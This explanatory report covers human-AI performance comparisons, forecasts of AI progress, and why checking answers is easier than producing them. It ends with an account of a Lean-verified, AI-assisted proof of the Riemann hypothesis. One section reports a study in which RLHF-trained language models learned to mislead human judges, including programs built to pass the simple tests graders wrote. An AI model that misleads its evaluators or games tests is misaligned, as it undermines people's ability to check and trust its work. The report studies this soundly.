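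The analysis of 106 experiments that the *JAMA* essay on doctors cited is a 2024 paper by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. Its experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so it describes an earlier generation of AI. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone. When the person alone was better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either. This is probably because people who are better at the task than the AI can tell when to overrule it, while people who are worse at it mostly overrule it by mistake. The combination did worse than the better of the two alone on decisions but tended to do better on tasks that involved creating something, although few of the experiments covered such tasks.

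Newer studies have not settled the question. In medicine, AI alone did better than doctors with AI in all three experiments described earlier. In advertising, Hyesoo Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that advertisements made entirely by AI attracted more clicks than those by human designers. Using AI to modify the designers' work brought no significant gain. These results go against the older pattern for creative tasks. In law, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 students realistic legal assignments in a 2025 trial, and the students with AI tools worked faster and often better. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it cannot show how much the students contributed.

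METR compared the cost of AI and human research by having six models enter a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR roughly estimates that each further 1% reduction cost them about $2,500 in labour. The models could spend up to $10,000 a run, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, cut the time by about 1% and 1.5%. AI was better value on small budgets, but people had overtaken every model by the time budgets reached $3,300. The experts' advantage was in finding improvements after the cheap ones had been made, though newer models could reduce that advantage.

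### What the forecasts are about

Amodei sees a decent chance that powerful AI will arrive within one to two years of January 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described similarly fast progress in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its first milestone is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the programming work of an AI company's best engineer, but faster, and that is cheap enough to run in many copies. The scenario placed this milestone in March 2027, but the group has since revised its forecasts.

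The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in spring 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist before 2100 and, assuming it would, a median arrival year of 2050. Together, these answers imply a roughly 40% chance by 2050. The median year in AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers is 2042.

These forecasters were predicting different things. A superhuman coder has to master one occupation. Amodei's system must surpass Nobel Prize winners, but only in most relevant fields. The institute's system need only beat a 90th-percentile professional, but in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AI took ten years longer to reach that level in one such occupation than in the rest, the institute's date would be delayed by ten years, but Amodei's might not change.

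AI Impacts' 2023 survey showed how much wording can matter. AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer was 2047. It asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their median was 2116. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. Since occupations are made of tasks, the second date should not be later than the first, yet it was 69 years later. Two forecasts that use different definitions could therefore be 15 years apart without any disagreement about AI. But definitions are unlikely to explain why Amodei's date is much earlier than the institute's, because his standard within each field is higher.

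### Slow adoption or a feedback loop

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that any replacement will be slow. They distinguish three stages that move at different paces: inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread too, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They think many jobs will shift towards specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

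Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that AI will go far beyond trained people in many kinds of real work, such as persuading people to act against their own interests. The debating and fundraising experiments of 2026 are some evidence against that prediction, although giving to Save the Children is hardly against the donor's interests. The two failed NeurIPS papers, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped to study, support their broader view. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* concludes that the agents lacked the judgement for such work.

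Those who expect fast replacement reply that AI research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to change. A company can use a new model to develop its successor the day training ends. If the successor is better at research, it speeds up the next round, and AI could quickly gain the skills it lacks today. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads METR's findings at Anthropic this way in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He considers them several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline and says a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

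METR's evidence supports part of this argument. Its researchers saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that they had no confidence in that conclusion because they had changed their minds about possible obstacles several times. They also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

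Faster progress can also have other causes. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the recent acceleration. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by researchers at Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

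The two sides are partly talking about different dates, since AI could become able to do a cardiologist's whole job years before hospitals let it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption would still hold after a sudden jump in ability, but their doubts about ability would not. Those doubts depend on whether judgement, which no program can easily score, keeps improving along with coding and mathematics, which a program can score. METR's November tests found a large difference between these two kinds of work, but METR has only just begun to measure judgement and has no long trend to extrapolate.

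## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

Programs can score answers in mathematics and coding because these answers are often much easier to check than to find. This can also let a weaker party check a stronger one's work. Someone working by hand might have to try more than 4,000 primes to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 2,027,651,281. But anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm in a few minutes that 44,021 and 46,061 are correct, even if the answer came from someone far better at arithmetic.

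Wei argues in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that this asymmetry between checking and producing answers has become one of the most important ideas in AI, because training by reward now works for many kinds of task. Such training requires repeatedly telling success from failure. Ease of checking may therefore help explain which skills AI systems gain fastest and which of their answers people can trust.

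### Short evidence and random questions

Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Whether a sudoku grid of any size has a solution is in NP, because the filled grid is the evidence. So is whether a salesman can visit every town on a list and return home within 1,000 kilometres, because anyone can add up the distances on a proposed route. Most computer scientists believe that answers to the hardest questions in NP are harder to find than to check, because decades of work have produced no fast method for finding them, but nobody has proved it.

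The definition doesn't require a "no" answer to be easy to check. A route of 990 kilometres shows that a short enough route exists, but nobody knows of comparably brief evidence that would always show there isn't one. Similarly, a person who finds a security hole in software can usually demonstrate it by breaking in, but showing that a program has no holes means ruling out every possible attack.

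A weak checker can check more by asking questions. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power asks random questions of an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who sees two colours will always be right, but if the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

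In an interactive proof, an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, but no prover, however clever, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. By 1990, computer scientists had shown that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is determining which player wins the board game Hex with perfect play on a board of any size.

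### Freivalds' test

In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a randomized check of matrix multiplication. The matrices here are square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. Each entry in the product of matrices A and B is found by multiplying the numbers in a row of A by the corresponding numbers in a column of B and adding the results. This takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries, so the standard method takes n³ multiplications.

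Suppose a powerful computer supplies a matrix C and claims that AB = C. A checker could repeat the whole calculation, but Rao (2023), in *Lecture 13*, sets out a cheaper way:

1. Pick a random vector r, which is a column of n numbers, by tossing a coin for each number to make it 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r. This gives Cr.
4. Reject C if the two columns differ anywhere, and otherwise let it pass this round.

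A correct C always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. The checker saves work by never calculating AB.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose C is the same except that it has 51 instead of 50. If r is (0, 1), then Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), so the checker rejects C. The checker also catches the error with (1, 1), but misses it with (0, 0) and (1, 0) because they multiply the wrong entry by zero. This C therefore passes one round with probability 1/2.

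No wrong C can have a better chance than that. Let D be AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Row i of Dr is a sum in which d is multiplied by the jth number in r. Suppose every coin except the jth has landed, so the rest of the sum is a fixed number s. The row then comes to s if the last coin gives 0 and s + d if it gives 1. Since d isn't zero, these totals can't both be zero, so at least one result of the last toss exposes the error.

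Raskhodnikova (2022), in *Randomness in Computing*, counts three matrix-vector products in each round, each taking n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, one round takes 3 million multiplications and twenty rounds take 60 million, compared with a billion for the standard product. A wrong C has at most a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of passing all twenty, which is less than one in a million. The saving grows with the size of the matrices, and twenty rounds need about a seventeenth of the standard product's multiplications at n = 1,000 but less than a thousandth at n = 100,000.

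By then the checker is almost certain that C is right, but has learned nothing from the test about how the computer found C or why any entry has the value it has.

### When no such test exists

Freivalds' test depends on an exact statement of what counts as correct, which "C equals AB" provides. It also depends on a check that is quick to run and that the supplier of the answer can't exploit. If the computer were given r = (1, 0) in advance, it could fill the second column of C with wrong numbers and still pass. Much of what experts produce fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

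Economic policy has no agreed standard of success. A government that raises interest rates may bring down inflation and put people out of work, and economists who agree on both effects can still disagree about whether the policy was right. They may also disagree about the effects, because nobody can rerun the same year with lower rates to see whether inflation would have fallen anyway.

A military or business strategy may have a clear aim, such as holding a city or doubling sales, but the result is a poor test of the plan. A bad plan can succeed by luck. An opponent can also study a good plan and respond to it, so the checker would have to anticipate every response to know that the plan was sound. Past cases help only if the opponent behaves as earlier ones did.

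A drug that people take at 50 to prevent dementia at 75 can have an exact standard for success, but the trial would take 25 years. Doctors can save time by measuring something that changes sooner, such as a protein in the blood, but they risk measuring the wrong thing. In the 1980s, many heart-attack survivors took drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. In a large trial reported in 1989, patients on two of these drugs died more often than those on a placebo. An AI system that used such a substitute measure to search for drugs could find many that improved the measure but did nothing for patients.

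Large software designs are hard to check because there are too many cases to test. Even a small program that takes two 32-bit numbers as input has about 18 billion billion possible input pairs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years. Programmers therefore test a few cases and reason about the rest. They also care about things no test can settle at delivery, such as whether another team will be able to change the design in five years.

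A buyer can sometimes remove the difficulty by refusing any answer that is hard to check. For example, the buyer could insist on a simpler program, or on one that comes with a formal proof in a language such as Lean. This works where a checkable version exists and takes little extra work to produce, but a government can't get an economic policy that comes with a proof.

### How well people judge AI's work

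When no mechanical test exists, a person has to judge the answer. The companies that built early chatbots also used human judgements in training, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training rewards the first model for answers with high predicted ratings. If people approve of some wrong answers, the first model may learn to produce more of them.

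*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small language models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. No participant knew whether a model had produced an output before or after RLHF training.

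The training barely changed how often the models were right, but it raised people's approval rate for their outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points. The table shows how often people misjudged the outputs overall and how often they approved wrong ones.

| Task and basis of the reward | Misjudged outputs, before and after | Approved wrong outputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
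| Reading, general ratings by chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the training, the readers in the first row were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random between the two options. They used the full three minutes both before and after the training, so laziness doesn't explain the errors.

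The programming result shows how gaming can arise without anyone intending it. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually judged a program by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, its wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote and still fail on harder cases. The programs were also more tangled, which made them harder to judge by reading. The reward was at fault, because models misled people far less often when they were rewarded for true correctness.

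These models are long out of date, and the judges were non-specialists working under time pressure. Companies now also have more tasks that programs can score, so they rely less on hurried human ratings. The experiment is best read as showing that training on human approval can make human checking less reliable. It doesn't give an error rate for today's systems or for top experts.

Specialists with more time do better, but their checks are slow and often incomplete. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines the reviews of the ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August. Both authors took part in a project that had collected 18 assessments by 27 August. No main result was left with a confirmed error, but three of the ten had only one assessment each. One reviewer of the proof of an inequality on the volumes of geometric shapes asked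 for minor changes, while another asked for major ones because several steps were too compressed to check independently.

One error that the project reported was the reviewer's own mistake. In an early audit, the reviewer objected to a step in a proof about quantum information. The objection was reasonable given the formula the reviewer had, but the software that extracted the PDF's text had dropped a bar over one symbol, turning a probability of failure into a probability of success. The project withdrew the objection after someone looked at the original page. Another of the ten results later gained support without anyone rereading its proof, when a mathematician proved a stronger theorem that implies OpenAI's conclusion if the definitions match.

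It seems easier for experts to confirm an error that someone has pointed out than to find it themselves. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in proofs by Anthropic's Opus model, and two experts confirmed 26 of them. In the other three, the judge had objected to a missing case, but the statement being proved did not include that case. The experts had the text of each alleged error, so this result is weak evidence of how many errors they would have found unaided, or how many the judge missed.

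Finding errors in an unmarked research paper can be nearly as hard as writing the paper, according to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025). Mathematicians usually save time by relying on what they know about the author. The essay quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who feels less motivated to read a machine-written paper carefully because its author produced what was plausible rather than what it believed to be true. He has a practical reason, since a human author's confidence is some evidence that a step works, while a language model may write just as confidently when there is a gap in the argument.

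### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. Researchers first described it in aviation. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, it causes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them.

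Wrong advice can make experts much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better but still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, so the figures don't show how often a real system would mislead a radiologist.

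A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested whether doctors trained to use AI would still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors took a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They then diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with error-free advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss in the flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did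 worse than they would have without any advice.

Doctors sometimes make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* points out that in the 2024 diagnosis trial described earlier, access to AI barely helped doctors, although the AI alone did far better. A good checker has to accept the AI's correct answers as well as catch its mistakes, and telling doctors to be more suspicious would help only with catching mistakes.

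More specific warnings may help with both. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a similar trial with 72 doctors and a newer version of ChatGPT. Some doctors saw the system's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, based on assessments from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The 95% range was 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small.

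Explanations are less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that an AI system's explanations of its advice do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check independently. People may therefore check least carefully when there is no mechanical test, which is when their judgement matters most.

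### Whether checking will fall behind

Some economists expect checking to become the main limit on what AI can contribute. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model in which each task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. In simplified form:

- cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)
- cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

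Doubling the computing power halves the first cost and leaves the second unchanged. An error that stops a program from running may show up in milliseconds, while the result of an investment in a new company may take years. In the model, this wait is a cost because someone is liable for the outcome until the wait ends. Experience lets experts foresee results sooner, but it also raises their wages. According to the paper, automation removes the junior work in which people gain experience.

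As computing gets cheaper, more tasks become cheap to automate but remain too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use the unchecked output because their competitors will. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, reports that AI systems already produce more code than any one person can realistically review, and that companies often release it anyway.

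OpenAI's ten mathematical results fit the argument. The company estimated that they were cheap to find, yet about six weeks after publication specialists had still not fully checked one of the proofs. But checking is expensive in the model partly because people are assumed to do it. When a computer runs Freivalds' test, cheaper computing lowers the cost of both producing and checking. The argument applies to work where the standard is vague or the test is slow, and much less to work that a program can score.

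AI may also take over some of the checking that people do now. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares the average marks that an automatic grader and human experts gave 14 AI models on difficult competition proofs. The correlation was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averages can agree even when individual marks are wrong, and the paper recommends using the grader alongside people. Agreement is weaker on research-level work. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports that a new grading method raised an AI grader's agreement with human evaluations from 54.2% to 63.3% for code used in proofs.

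Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI is a tempting shortcut, because both systems may have the same blind spots. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) provides some support for this. Its grader, built on OpenAI's o3 model, made errors on 28.9% of the solutions o3 wrote, but on no more than 23.3% of those from other models. The difference is modest, and using a different company's model as the checker might reduce it.

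The paper's measure of the danger is also imprecise. It is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can afford to check. If AI could do half of all tasks and people could check only the other half, the result would be zero, although nobody could check any of AI's work. The danger depends on how far the two sets overlap, which the paper measures separately as the "verifiable share".

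Not every answer needs its own check. If 1% of a system's answers are wrong, an inspector who examines 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error, whether the system produced ten thousand answers or ten billion. This works for the same reason as Freivalds' random vector, provided that the system can't tell which answers the inspector will choose. Sampling can keep the amount of checking nearly constant as output grows, but only if the inspector can judge the answers in the sample. Sampling is also poor protection against rare disasters. If one answer in a million would kill a patient, a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss it.

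## Machine-written proofs that no person has read through

Checking a sample can miss a rare error, but a computer can check every step of a formal proof. In November 2026, mathematicians used this method to certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a day after its release, although it ran to 17 million lines of code and nobody had read it through. How far that certificate can be trusted depends on what the computers checked and what they left to people.

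### How Lean checks a proof

Lean appeared in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Microsoft developed it to verify that software works as intended, and mathematicians soon began using it for proofs.

A simple example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first defines a whole number n as even if some whole number k satisfies n = k + k, then states that if m and n are even, so is m + n. To prove this, the author writes m as a + a and n as b + b, then offers a + b as the number that gives m + n when doubled. The last step, that (a + a) + (b + b) equals (a + b) + (a + b), follows from rules of addition already in Lean's library.

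Lean turns this argument into one long expression, in which every step names the rule it uses and the objects it applies the rule to. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the expression if any step breaks a rule, so nobody has to trust the other programs, including AI systems, that may have suggested the steps.

The kernel can't check whether a definition is the one the author meant. If the author had allowed k to be a fraction, 7 would count as even, because it is 3.5 + 3.5, and so would every other whole number. Lean would still accept a proof that the sum of two "even" numbers is "even", but the theorem would be worthless. A person therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, though not the proof.

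A person also has to know what the proof assumes. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, relies on three axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are interchangeable.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.
- `Quot.sound`: when mathematicians group equivalent objects together, as they group 1/2 with 2/4, equivalent objects belong to the same group.

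An author could cheat by adding the desired theorem as a fourth axiom. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes the added one. Authors can also leave gaps with the placeholder `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a step without a proof, so checkers look for that too.

The kernel could also be faulty. Lean has had bugs like any other software, so its website goes too far in saying that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that programmers usually address this by writing versions of the kernel in several programming languages, since a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another.

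### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, the function's value is the endless sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … Mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to every complex number (a number with a real part and an imaginary part) except 1. The extended function equals zero at every negative even number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

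The positions of these zeros determine how much the distribution of primes can differ from what is expected. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is off by 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). If the hypothesis is true, the error at that point is at most about 1.1 million, and a similar limit applies to numbers far too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

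On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note on his website that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He released Lean code instead of a paper, and Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts the code at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

In the note, Alpöge said that a written version would be unreadable, and that he had reached "250,000+ pages" when he tried to make one. Many news reports gave this as the proof's length. On 23 November he said the number was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He also admitted that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material. The proof is in the Lean files, so the joke doesn't affect it.

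Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before the announcement. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can check the files, so readers don't have to take the word of a company with a commercial interest in the claim.

### What the checks established

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement certifying both the statement and the proof, and the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, endorsed it. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code without finding an error, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a detailed record of his checks. The table combines the results from both.

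| Possible fault | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem isn't really the Riemann hypothesis | Two tools compared it with Mathlib's definition | Exact match |
| The proof assumes something unproved | List the axioms behind its five main theorems | Only the three standard axioms |
| Some of the code doesn't work | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Lean's kernel has a bug | Run separately written checkers | All accepted the proof |
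| Hidden code interferes with the checker | Check an exported copy that can't run any code | Accepted |

The first check depends on Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis being right. That definition was public long before the proof, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project it came from. It says that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because Lean requires the function to have a value there, although it is undefined at that point in ordinary mathematics. A specialist can compare this short statement with Riemann's in minutes. Checking the definition of the zeta function takes longer, but still only a tiny fraction of the work of reading 17 million lines.

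Sutherland also tested whether the new theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. If the definition had contained an error, one of those proofs might have failed.

Two of the checkers were surprisingly fast. One, nanoda, written in the programming language Rust, accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes, and the other, con-leche, took just over three. A third checker, lean4lean, initially hit a step limit in five files but accepted them after Sutherland raised it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that someone rebuilt the project on a machine with no network connection and got an identical export of more than 61.5 billion bytes. By 22 November, Lean's official kernel had accepted every file separately, but its check of the complete export was still running.

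The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the proof could be wrong only if every checking program had an unnoticed bug. Separate bugs are unlikely to coincide, but the programs follow the same logical rules, so a flaw in those rules could make them all accept a false proof. The joint statement also addressed this possibility. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Those guarantees depend on assumptions too, but a mistake would now have to get past several kinds of check.

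In this report's terms, the result is verified but not understood, and mathematicians' remaining doubts about the proof seem small. Soon after the announcement, Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reported that James Maynard of the University of Oxford was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was right. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet.

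The certificate also covers one generalised form of the hypothesis, which applies to all Dirichlet L-functions. These are sums like the zeta function, but with the terms multiplied by numbers in a repeating pattern. One example is 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, which helps mathematicians compare primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave 3. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't automatically extend to wider families of functions.

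The company Axiom Math announced such an extension on 29 November. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the new code compiles but adds three axioms taken from published theorems. Someone still has to check that each axiom matches its theorem, so the extension isn't yet as well supported as Alpöge's result.

### Who designed the proof

Alpöge's note says that he chose the direction of the collaboration and Claude took the work further than he could follow. He started from the method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a comparable result in an easier setting.

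Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that is zero many times over at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero ten times over at each solution, the equation has at most 100 solutions. Stepanov used calculus to show that the zeros repeat, but this technique doesn't work for whole numbers.

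Alpöge's proof replaces the technique with a long chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* says that he found the substitute and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Freedom Bunker's account of the same note credits Claude with the chain itself. Both report that he credited Claude with decisive steps, and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

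He also said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. In a footnote, he added that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He intends to understand the argument and write it up properly.

There is little evidence of how much of this work Claude could have done alone. The announcement omitted the version of the model he used, and MeNow's *Claude face à Riemann* notes that the published material includes no procedure an ordinary subscriber could repeat.

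People designed the best-known earlier computer proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that every map must contain at least one of a long list of arrangements. A computer then confirmed that none of these arrangements could occur in the smallest map that would need a fifth colour. Nobody could check all the cases by hand, but any mathematician could learn why checking them would settle the question.

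Thomas Hales used a similar approach to prove Kepler's conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges. He reduced the problem to a large but finite set of calculations, and announced in 1998 that computers had completed them. After years of checking, the referees were only 99% certain that the proof was correct. Hales then led a team that finished a formal proof in 2014.

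More recently, the mathematician Peter Scholze wrote a proof so complicated that he feared he had missed something. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he asked Kevin Buzzard whether it could be put into Lean, which later confirmed it. Scholze needed assurance about an argument he had devised, whereas Alpöge has that assurance about a proof but doesn't yet understand all of it.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

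The proof may be easier to understand than its length suggests. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that a volunteer project found the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, including many established theories that Mathlib didn't yet contain. A paper written for mathematicians could often cite such a theory in a line, but a formal proof has to include all of it.

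The volunteers found that deleting unused code would shorten the proof by only about 8%, and they couldn't get the shorter version to compile. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions. They had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it across the boundaries between the original files, and then restructured it. Some parts needed completely different arguments.

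The compact version has about 76,000 lines, or 0.4% of the original. The other, which the team designed to be easier to read, has about 300,000. These figures leave out comments and blank lines, which bring the totals to about 113,000 and 477,000, according to Head Topics' *Riemann hypothesis*. Both versions prove the same main theorems. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, announced on 26 November that he had finished checking the compact version, and the checking software had found no errors.

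Claude wrote all the code and explanations in both versions, while the researchers gave directions and suggestions. No mathematician had read either version in full when Anthropic's researchers released them. Shortening the proof still helped readers, and Lean made it much safer to do. A mathematician who cuts a long written argument can easily remove something essential without noticing, but here a computer could recheck all of the shortened proof.

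Lines of code are a poor guide to how long a readable proof would be. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes a project in which AI agents turned 7,654 pages of advanced mathematics into about 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,100 lines a page. At that rate, the original proof would fill about 8,300 pages and the compact one only 36. The 36-page estimate is far too low, because Rubinstein's unfinished explanation already runs to 265 pages. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects a readable version to be less than 10,000 pages, and perhaps less than 1,000, according to Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*.

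Rubinstein, with help from three AI systems, has set out the central argument in 15 steps. One of its main ideas is a conflict between size and divisibility. A nonzero whole number divisible by 1,000 must be at least 1,000 away from zero. The proof builds objects that must be highly divisible, then uses limits on their size to restrict how the primes can behave. Two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, are attempts to follow the whole proof in ordinary mathematical language. AI did much of the work on both, and by the end of November people had not completed an independent review of either.

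### A rival proof and the Clay prize

Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a second claimed proof without AI. He shared the 900-page draft with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford University made it public a few hours after the announcement. Understanding AI reported the following week that the draft was unfinished and mathematicians were still working through it. They can ask Masullo why he took each step, but they don't yet know whether all the steps are right.

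The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. The institute has since moved the hypothesis to a list of "active problems", according to Head Topics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*, although that summary gives the wrong name for the proof's author.

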